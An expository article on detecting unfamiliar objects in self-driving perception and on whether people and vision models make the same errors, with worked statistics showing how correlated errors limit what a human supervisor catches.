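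Researchers use the name FPR95 for two different rates, which makes results easy to misread. *DAVIS* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses it for the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones, which is a miss rate. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses it for the share of familiar pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones, which is a false alarm rate.

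How well detectors recognize unknown images depends heavily on how much those images differ from the known classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a detector using a multimodal language model had an AUROC of 0.996 on "far" images, which look nothing like the known classes. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) scored 0.97 on far images of textures and 0.84 on "near" images, which resemble the known classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares 13 detectors on near images. Their average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, with the lowest below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An overturned trailer has the same wheels and panels as an upright one, so it is probably one of the harder cases.

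### Detection on the road

Shoeb and colleagues compared detectors on two sets of photographs of obstacles on roads. They preferred to measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), because obstacles fill very few pixels. A detector scores 100 if it can flag every obstacle pixel without flagging anything else. The table shows four of the detectors, with false alarms counted at the threshold where each detector catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

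| Detector | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | Obstacle Track: false alarms | LostAndFound: AUPRC | LostAndFound: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA: flags pixels that every known class rejects | 95.1 | 0.08% | 79.3 | 22.6% |
| PixOOD: compares features with those of known classes | 88.9 | 0.3% | 85.1 | 4.5% |
| Low softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.6% | 30.1 | 33.2% |
| Uncertainty across several networks | 1.1 | 77.2% | 2.9 | 82.0% |

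The best methods detect unknown obstacles far better than softmax confidence does, so a system forced to choose among known classes will not necessarily miss them. But RbA's false alarms rose from fewer than one pixel in 1,000 to more than one in five on a different set of photographs, which suggests that a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another road.

Both tests are also easier than real driving. They count only what is on the road surface, contain 31 and seven kinds of obstacle respectively, and ignore flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, though a distant object can easily be smaller than that. The area under a curve can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a car needs one, and its developers have few labelled examples of unknown objects to help them set it. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods work only within a narrow range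 of thresholds.

The scores are lower when researchers count whole objects. On the first set of photographs, RbA's score for finding complete obstacles was 57.4 out of 100. In Mohan and colleagues' altered Waymo videos, which include pavements and other ground, a smaller version of RbA scored 31.9 and the best method scored 34.6. That best score is the product of 79.8% for the accuracy of the outlines and 43.4% for finding the objects without false alarms, so the outlines were good and the main difficulty was finding the objects. These were research models using cameras alone, and the lighting on the inserted objects was only approximately right, so the figures are not failure rates for any company's cars.

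Detection from lidar has improved quickly from a low base. Li, Xiang and colleagues trained a network to flag artificial obstacles, which they made by raising patches of road in the lidar data into smooth bumps. On a test with real road hazards, the network reached an average precision (a measure much like AUPRC) of 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) describes a way to detect obstacles on the road without identifying them. The method uses a general-purpose segmentation model to find the road, then treats any part of it where the model's confidence is low as a possible obstacle. On its own, this also flags manhole covers, lane markings and the car's own bonnet, so the method estimates depth from the image and keeps only regions whose depth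 differs enough from that of the road around them.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unknown objects are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains an unknown object, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 scenes, it would flag about 510, of which nine or ten would contain an unknown object. A car that braked hard at every flag would be dangerous. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unknown objects. People searching for rare tumours face the same trade-off.

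Training on examples of strange objects raises d′ but worsens performance on familiar classes. Shoeb and colleagues saw segmentation of familiar classes worsen by about two percentage points. Li and colleagues found that one network's accuracy on familiar classes in altered images fell by more than ten points, apparently because training had made it assign high uncertainty to too many inputs. A developer may therefore have to choose between a system that recognises an upside-down lorry as a lorry and one that flags it as strange.

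### What the newest models still get wrong

The most capable general-purpose models rarely make the crude errors of older classifiers, but their vision is less reliable than their other abilities would suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable, because someone who is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

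In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, although only 316 of the questions (58%) include an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text.

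Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore harder for models than a random selection would be, and it does not measure how often they fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues also did not choose questions for their novelty, but the results are relevant because they show that a model can fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person, and that one success does not guarantee the next.

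Other tests show how uneven these abilities are. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets tasks that require looking back and forth over an image, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. But in *FlowBench* (2026), Astra was right on 85.6% of questions about which objects lie within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for people, though the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

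### The same error in every copy

Li, Xiang and colleagues note that networks tend to favour the classes that dominated their training data, such as road and buildings, over rare ones. This resembles the human habit of dismissing rare targets, but the network acquires it in training rather than during a long shift. A perception system does not startle, tire or let its attention drift, and it processes an empty stretch of road the same way however many it has already processed.

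People also differ from one another, as the startled pilots did, so drivers passing the trailer would not all take it for mist. But a thousand cars running the same network, with much the same view, could all label it "road sign".

Different models share some errors too. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed all three attempts on 16% of its 2,876 questions. For counting questions, the figure was 62%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, on tasks at least five of them failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause, such as missing a decisive visual cue. Trying again or asking a different model would therefore catch some errors but leave many of the most persistent ones. A software update can correct an error in every car at once, but only after someone has discovered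 it.

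## Do people and machines misclassify the same things?

If every copy of a network labels the overturned trailer "road sign", comparing one copy with another won't reveal the error. A driver is a better check only to the extent that the driver misclassifies different scenes. Researchers have mostly studied this by showing people and networks the same pictures of everyday objects and comparing which ones each gets wrong. So far, people and networks seem to share more errors than chance would produce, but fewer than people share with one another. The size of the gap depends on the model and the difficulty of the images.

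### Measuring the overlap

Two accurate observers agree on most cases even if they work in completely different ways, because both are usually right. Error consistency (κ) corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with networks, adapting a statistic that psychologists and doctors already used to measure agreement between raters.

The first step is to score every answer as right or wrong. If observers A and B have accuracies p(A) and p(B), and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p(A) × p(B) of cases and both be wrong on a share (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B)). The sum of the two is the agreement expected by chance:

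expected agreement = p(A) × p(B) + (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B))

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which they really were both right or both wrong. κ is the excess of observed over expected agreement, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the observers err on exactly the same cases, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than expected by chance.

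If a driver and a camera system each label 1,000 images and each gets 900 right, chance alone would make both right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they agree on 88%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

| | Images if errors are unrelated (κ = 0) | Images if κ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
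| Only the driver right | 90 | 60 |
| Only the camera system right | 90 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |

A κ of 0.33 may sound low, but here it means four times as many joint errors as chance would produce.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of κ, in which one observer copies the other's result on some cases and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of cases copied (a third in this example) and also equals the error correlation φ.

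κ is harder to interpret when one observer is much better than the other. If a person is right on 90% of images and a network on 50%, they cannot agree on more than 60%, even if the network also fails on every image that the person gets wrong. Expected agreement is 50%, so κ cannot exceed 0.20. A low κ can therefore mean that two observers fail on different things, or just that one of them fails much more often.

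### The first comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to answers from ten people and 17 networks. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Sixteen of the networks were standard ones trained on ImageNet, and the other was CORnet-S, which its developers designed to imitate the brain's visual system. The table gives results for the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

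| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50, a standard network, and a person (average) | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person (average) | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

In all three experiments, the networks' errors overlapped more with one another than people's errors did. The highest overlap for any pair was 0.793, between two networks with quite different designs, one with 18 layers and one with 121. Overlap between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings but higher for silhouettes, where the more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

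The difference between 0.331 and 0.068 exaggerates how differently people and networks see, though it is often taken as evidence of a fundamental difference. Only the shape counted as correct, so people averaged 78% and ResNet-50, which mostly went by texture, got 18%. With accuracies that far apart, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12 on average, so ResNet-50's 0.068 was more than half the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues also reported a gap on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both about 96% accurate, but that comparison included only two people.

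The same problem affects a follow-up test of networks trained to rely more on shape. As the proportion of shape-based decisions rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Some of that rise may have come from the networks' greater accuracy, since shape-based answers were scored as correct.

### Newer models and stranger images

Later models have moved closer to people. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared classifiers made from text-to-image generators, along with many conventional classifiers, with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. For generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the researchers added noise to each test image and had the generator reconstruct it once for each category, using prompts like "A bad photo of a dog". The classifier's answer was the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original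 image.

| Model | Decisions based on shape | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (image generator) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP (matches images to text) | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B (very large classifier) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Of the models, Imagen made the most human-like errors, but people's errors still overlapped substantially more with each other's than with Imagen's. The most accurate model did not make the most human-like errors. Relying on shape doesn't guarantee human-like errors either. A ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained and tested on noisy images based 78% of its decisions on shape, but its κ with people was only 0.18.

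Small differences in such a table deserve little weight. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images per comparison, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed the data behind two popular benchmarks and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between models are not statistically significant.

Greater accuracy on strange images has not made errors much more human-like either. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on six distortions that are rare even in the huge image collections used to train modern models. One rebuilds a picture from tiles of other pictures, and another covers most of it with small stickers. The 19 human participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best person averaged 55% accuracy and the best model 67%. The model's lead was largest where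 geometric shapes hid most of the object (81% against 40%). It also led on the sticker images (53% against 36%), possibly because models can use scraps of background that people ignore. Yet no model's κ with people exceeded about 0.45, and the values covered much the same range as those of older models on older tests. Only one person saw each image, so the researchers could not measure how much people's errors overlapped with each other's.

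### A scale built from human difficulty

Averaging over many distortions can hide a lot, because slight blur is a very different test from blur so heavy that nobody can recognise anything. There is also no obvious way to say how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise, and it is unclear what out-of-distribution (OOD) should mean for people, who have no training set. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by ranking images by how much harder they are for people than undistorted ones.

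They used existing data on 14 types of distortion at various strengths, with four people for each combination. To compare accuracies, they first converted each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The score for a distortion at a given strength is then

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

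On undistorted images the logits averaged 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) would therefore score about −4.6, meaning 4.6 standard deviations below that average. Researchers can use these scores to match different kinds of distortion by difficulty. For example, a particular amount of blur was about as hard as a particular amount of a filter that keeps only fine detail, although the resulting images look nothing alike.

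A statistical procedure that looks for clusters divided the scores into four groups:

| Regime | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| Reference | They do about as well as on undistorted images |
| Near-OOD | Accuracy falls moderately |
| Far-OOD | Accuracy falls a lot, at different rates for different distortions |
| Extreme-OOD | They do no better than guessing |

The difficulty groups seem to reflect more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues also compared which categories people confused with which. Grouping the images by difficulty accounted for people's confusions much better than grouping them by type of distortion. Mild and severe versions of the same distortion can therefore produce quite different mistakes, which is a reason not to average their results.

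Xu and colleagues then compared people with 31 models, leaving out the extreme regime, where there is little for anyone to recognise. In both the near and far regimes, people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with those of almost any model. Among people, κ was high and fairly even across near-OOD distortions, which suggests that certain images become ambiguous for nearly everyone once their quality drops a little. In the far regime, κ varied more between distortions and fell sharply for some, so which images a person got wrong depended more on the person.

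This gives some support to the idea that a human supervisor adds something another model would not. It also means a second human supervisor is likely to share many of the first one's errors, particularly on moderately difficult images.

### The same wrong answer or a different one

κ registers only whether each answer is right. "Mist" and "road sign" count as a joint error just as two answers of "parked van" would, although only the matching pair would look like confirmation.

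Misclassification agreement measures how often wrong answers match. It takes only the cases where both observers are wrong and applies the same correction for chance to the labels they gave:

misclassification agreement = (share with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The chance figure depends on how often each observer uses each label. In the earlier example, the driver and the camera system were both wrong on 40 images. Suppose they would give the same wrong label on 10% of these by chance, but actually do so on 55%. Misclassification agreement is then (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. Anyone comparing their answers would see a disagreement on 78 of the camera system's 100 errors, 60 where the driver was right and 18 where the driver was wrong in a different way. The other 22 would go unnoticed. If misclassification agreement were zero, only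 four would go unnoticed, although κ would still be 0.33.

Xu and colleagues found that people often gave the same wrong answer to near-OOD images. They suggest that mild distortion can create a "false lead" by making an object look like one specific other thing. Some of these false leads also misled models, and several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. For far-OOD images, agreement on wrong answers fell faster than κ did. The difference was clearest for low-contrast images, where people largely agreed on which ones they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong answer when they were wrong.

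If this carries over to real scenes, comparing a person's answer with a machine's should detect joint errors more reliably on very strange input than on mildly strange input. A joint error may be more likely to go unnoticed with a trailer that looks a bit like a parked van than with one that looks like nothing in particular, though people and machines would also make more errors on the second trailer.

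### Rankings that change with difficulty

To rank the models, Xu and colleagues averaged κ and misclassification agreement for each model and divided the result by the equivalent figure for pairs of people. They compared three families of models: convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text.

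| Regime | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

A model that makes human-like mistakes on slightly degraded images may not make them on badly degraded ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks depend on fine texture, which usually goes along with shape until severe distortion destroys it. They did not test this explanation directly. Vision transformers had the least human-like errors in the near regime, even though they were often more accurate.

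These results call for caution, partly because four people per condition is very few for estimating how far people's errors overlap, and every model is compared against that estimate. The distortions are artificial, and the models are older and include none of the general-purpose models that companies now deploy. Differences in accuracy also make κ hard to interpret. It fell almost to zero for convolutional networks on heavily blurred and noisy images, but people often outperformed models on blurred images, and a network that gets nearly everything wrong must have a κ near zero with someone who doesn't. Dividing by the κ between people does not correct for this.

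The scale also measures difficulty, which is not quite the same as novelty. People did not find photographs turned on their side significantly harder than upright ones, so they hardly count as novel on the scale. But all three image generators that Jaini and colleagues tested were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated images. An overturned trailer may well also be easy for people and hard for some machines, and a scale based only on human difficulty would not single it out.

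### Do images that fool machines also fool people?

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often in ways that are hard to see, to make a network misclassify it. If such changes never affected people, any attentive supervisor could correct the resulting errors. Early examples seemed to have no effect on people, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that the alterations could push them towards the wrong answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to images designed to fool it, and people did better than chance. This shows that people have some insight into the machine's mistakes, but not that they would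 make the same ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. When people had to say which of two images looked more like a cat, for example, they were slightly more likely to choose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat.

These effects are real but mostly small, and they involve leanings more than outright errors. In a more striking but anecdotal case, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience consistently misread two attacked images the same way the model did. The demonstration was informal and used a short list of possible answers. The model was also unusually resistant to attacks, so changing its answer may require changes that people can see.

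Developers can make networks more resistant to adversarial images by training them on such images with the correct labels. Images designed to influence these "robust" networks affect people more predictably, which might suggest that robust networks categorize images much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images built to make two robust networks disagree. They searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one network confidently labelled as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. The search produced 1,008 strange but object-like pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

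Each of the four networks used to build the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw a picture matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The networks matched people's choices about half the time partly because of the study's design. The two networks behind each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice, and the four networks' scores had to average about 50%. The more informative finding is that none of the four stood out as more human-like. A network that judged these pictures as people do would have scored around 86%.

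The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. On average, these networks matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks were no closer to people. Reznik and colleagues selected pictures that similar networks classified differently, so the gap may be smaller on strange images in general. They also measured agreement on categories rather than shared errors, because a picture halfway between a lion and a race car has no correct answer. Still, the result suggests that people can be sure, and widely agree, about what a strange object is while a robust network confidently labels it as something else.

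### What recent vision-language models share with people

Most of these studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included some recent models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, though neither is its developer's most capable model. The study put 960 two-choice questions about images to 20 models and 100 people online. The questions came from ten existing tests and covered things like where objects are and which caption fits a picture. They were not designed to be novel.

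The researchers showed people the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and had them read the question either before or after it. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the image briefly and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%.

For each question, Kang and colleagues compared each model's answer with the majority answer of the four to nine people who saw it under the same conditions. The highest κ between a model and the majority was about 0.4. When people had read the question first and had unlimited time, the κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63. So, as in the older experiments, people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble those of recent models. Most of the models that process the image and question together, including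 Gemini, overlapped most with people who had unlimited time. Models that process the image and question separately overlapped most with people who had only a glimpse, but Kang and colleagues caution that this is roughly what would be expected from those models' lower accuracy.

Even with a κ of this size, people can still struggle to correct the errors of a very accurate model. Judging by its accuracy, Gemini got about 62 of the 960 questions wrong. The majority answer among people with unlimited time was right on 28 of these, just under half, compared with roughly 90% of all the questions. These figures are approximate because the researchers averaged accuracy over several versions of the prompt. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the majority and Gemini were both wrong, they gave the same answer.

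Some of this overlap may come from the test rather than from human vision. Three of the ten question sets, which included many questions about small details in large images, accounted for 76% of the questions that people got wrong and strong models got right. People could not zoom in, and a supervisor who can might do much better. The strongest models also rarely failed together on questions that people found easy. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly with unlimited time, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models that read image and question together.

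Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer after a glimpse or a longer look. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but the new answers were no closer to people's actual answers. At least for now, an organisation will have to test its supervisors to find out which of a model's errors they would share.

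## How does error correlation change what a supervisor can catch?

An organisation that tests its supervisor and its machine separately on the same cases can work out how many of the machine's errors the supervisor would catch. It needs three numbers: the supervisor's error rate (e_H), the machine's error rate (e_M) and the error correlation between them (φ). The share of cases on which both are wrong is then

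P(both wrong) = e_H·e_M + φ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds regardless of why the errors coincide. Dividing the result by e_M gives the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor repeats, and one minus that share is the catch rate.

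Suppose a camera system and a supervisor watching the same video each label 10,000 road scenes "clear" or "blocked", without access to each other's answers. Of these scenes, 9,000 are ordinary, and the system mislabels 1% of them and the supervisor 2%. The other 1,000 are novel, like the overturned trailer, and the system mislabels 30% of them and the supervisor 40%. Within each kind of scene, their errors are unrelated. These invented figures give the following counts.

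| | Ordinary scenes | Novel scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,732 | 420 | 9,152 |
| Only the machine wrong | 88 | 180 | 268 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 178 | 280 | 458 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 120 | 122 |

Overall, the machine is wrong on 3.9% of scenes and the supervisor on 5.8%. Both fail on 1.22% of scenes, more than five times the 0.23% expected if their errors were unrelated. As a result, the supervisor catches 69% of the machine's errors instead of the expected 94%.

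The error correlation (φ) here is only 0.22, but how much harm a given φ does depends on the error rates. If the machine improved until it was wrong on 1% of scenes, while φ and the supervisor's error rate stayed the same, the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches would fall to 43%, though fewer errors would go undetected in total.

When errors are rare, their correlation also cannot be strongly negative. Even if these two observers never failed on the same scene, φ would be only −0.05. For accurate observers, complementary errors therefore have a correlation close to zero in practice.

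### Correlation without influence

In the example, neither observer affects the other, and their errors are unrelated within each kind of scene. The correlation arises because both find novel scenes harder. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the software and the reader search an X-ray separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

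P(both miss) = P(machine misses)·P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the X-rays that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. For the road scenes it is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.01) × (0.40 − 0.02), or 0.99%, which is the difference between 0.23% and 1.22%.

Hiding the machine's answer from the supervisor prevents influence, but it does not remove this covariance. It would help if the machine and the supervisor found different scenes hard. Suppose half of the novel scenes resemble the trailer on its side, which people find easy, and the machine is wrong on 55% of these and the supervisor on 5%. The other half are dim and grainy, and the machine is wrong on 5% of these and the supervisor on 75%. Their error rates on novel scenes are still 30% and 40%, but the catch rate rises from 69% to 91%.

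The catch rate also depends on the mix of cases. If only 2% of scenes were novel instead of 10%, the original two observers' catch rate would be 84%, though neither observer had improved. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about medical trials, which include far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. They recommend estimating failure rates separately for each class of case, then reweighting them to match the clinic's mix of cases.

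They also consider what happens when the reader does see the software's marks. For each class of case they define a "coherence index", which is the reader's miss rate when the software fails minus the reader's miss rate when it succeeds. In their illustration, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult:

| | Software misses | Reader misses, if software failed | Reader misses, if software succeeded | Coherence index |
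|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 7% | 18% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Difficult cancers | 41% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |

Readers and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers the combined miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although it removes fewer of the software's misses. Even if the software were perfect, the combined miss rate would be 16.6% unless the readers improved.

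A coherence index can be high even when people are not following the machine. In the road example, the supervisor is wrong on 31% of the scenes that the machine gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. That gives an index of 0.26, even though the supervisor never saw the machine's answers. Strigini and colleagues warn that mixing easy and difficult cases in one class can produce this pattern, and that distinguishing the effect of mixing from real influence may take a much larger trial.

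### Six ways to settle a disagreement

No rule for settling disagreements can correct the 122 scenes that both observers get wrong. When only one observer is wrong, the team can still get the right answer, but how often it does depends on its rule. The table shows results for six rules, first on the road scenes and then for two observers with the same error rates but uncorrelated errors.

| What happens when they disagree | Undetected errors, φ = 0.22 | Undetected errors, φ = 0 |
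|---|---|---|
| The machine's answer stands | 3.90% | 3.90% |
| The supervisor's answer stands | 5.80% | 5.80% |
| A coin toss decides | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| Someone picks the right answer 80% of the time | 2.67% | 2.08% |
| Someone always picks the right answer (oracle ceiling) | 1.22% | 0.23% |
| The vehicle makes a safe stop | 1.22% | 0.23% |

If the supervisor always prevails, the team's error rate equals the supervisor's, so making the errors less correlated does not lower it. With φ at 0.22, the supervisor corrects 268 machine errors and makes 458 false overrides. With uncorrelated errors, the supervisor would make 367 corrections and 557 false overrides. Each additional shared error removes one correction and one false override, so in both cases the team makes 190 more errors than the machine would alone.

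To beat the machine alone, a supervisor has to pick the right answer in more than 63% of disagreements, and people may well fall short of that. A supervisor who judged disagreements no better than the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data would have an error rate of 4.8%, barely better than if they settled each disagreement by tossing a coin. Removing the correlation entirely would lower that only to 4.6%. Correlation limits how well the team can do, but a team this far below the limit would gain much more from a better rule for settling disagreements than from a lower φ.

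If the vehicle stops whenever the person and the machine disagree, nobody has to judge who is right, and the rule catches every machine error that disagreement can reveal. However, the vehicle stops on 7.3% of scenes, and in 63% of those stops the machine was right. The rule also assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be in the middle of a motorway. If the errors were unrelated, the vehicle would stop more often, on 9.2% of scenes. The vehicle therefore stops less often as correlation rises, and a manager who watched only the number of stops would wrongly think that things were improving.

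Recognising novelty would help catch the errors that both observers make. If the vehicle stopped at every novel scene as well as at every disagreement, it would stop on 12.7% of scenes and leave about two undetected errors in 10,000. But this requires reliable detection of novel scenes, and out-of-distribution detectors are often poor at it. Knowing that a scene is novel also doesn't help the supervisor decide whom to believe. In this example the machine is the more accurate observer on both familiar and novel scenes, so a supervisor needs some evidence about the particular scene to overrule it.

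### When evidence comes in degrees

The supervisor's and the machine's answers alone don't show how strong the evidence was for each. A supervisor may be certain that the lane is blocked while the machine only slightly favours "clear", and a good rule would take that difference in confidence into account.

Suppose half the scenes are blocked and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each observer's evidence is a score with random noise, scaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Blocked scenes score higher on average, by d_H for the human and d_M for the machine. These differences are the observers' sensitivities. The noise correlation, r, measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together among scenes of the same kind.

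A team can add the scores together with weights w_H and w_M. The average gap between blocked and clear scenes is then w_H·d_H + w_M·d_M, and the variance of the noise is w_H² + w_M² + 2r·w_H·w_M. The gap is largest relative to the noise when w_H is proportional to d_H − r·d_M, and w_M to d_M − r·d_H. Substituting those weights gives the sensitivity of the ideal team:

d_team² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2r·d_H·d_M) / (1 − r²)

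The noise correlation r differs from the error correlation φ, which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong and shrinks when errors are rare. If the errors in the road example had come from bell-curve evidence like this, a φ of 0.22 would have required an r of about 0.5.

The next table uses the formula to pair an AI that is right 93.3% of the time (d_M = 3) with three supervisors.

| Supervisor's own accuracy | Team accuracy, r = 0 | Team accuracy, r = 1/3 | Team accuracy, r = 2/3 |
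|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3% (d_H = 3) | 98.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| 84.1% (d_H = 2) | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| 69.1% (d_H = 1) | 94.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% |

A supervisor as good as the AI adds something at any correlation r below 1. The weaker the supervisor is relative to the AI, the more independent the supervisor's evidence has to be. That evidence stops adding anything once r reaches the supervisor's sensitivity divided by the AI's, because its ideal weight is then zero. This happens at r = 2/3 for the supervisor with a d_H of 2 and at r = 1/3 for the one with a d_H of 1.

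Suppose the evidence consists of separate clues of equal value, and the AI has nine while the supervisor has four of those nine. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of clues, so the two sensitivities are in the ratio 3 to 2 and the correlation is 2/3. The supervisor adds nothing because the AI already has all four of the supervisor's clues. If the supervisor instead had four clues that the AI lacked, the team's accuracy would rise to 96.4%.

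The last figure in the table shows the weakest supervisor helping more at a high correlation than at a low one. This happens because the supervisor's ideal weight falls to zero as the correlation rises, then turns negative. The ideal team then subtracts the supervisor's score, using it as a measure of the noise that both share. A real oversight scheme is unlikely to treat a supervisor's alarm as evidence that all is well, so in practice the supervisor's contribution stops at zero.

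The formula can also be used to check bolder claims. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time on unrelated evidence each have a sensitivity of 1.68. Together they have a sensitivity of 2.38, or an accuracy of about 88%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the best possible team accuracy that puts this pair at about 98%. That cannot be right, because both judges are wrong on 4% of cases, so even someone who always chose the better answer would reach only 96%. The paper also states that two such judges cannot gain from pooling if their error correlation is 0.8 or more. But under the signal detection model it starts from, equally good judges gain at any correlation below 1, though the gain becomes very small as the correlation approaches 1.

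### Teams of people and image classifiers

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derived an expression of the same form as d_team for tasks with many possible answers. To test their model, they distorted 1,200 photographs at four strengths and had 145 people sort them into 16 categories, rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. The model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two networks, or one of each, and estimated the correlation between the evidence behind each set of answers.

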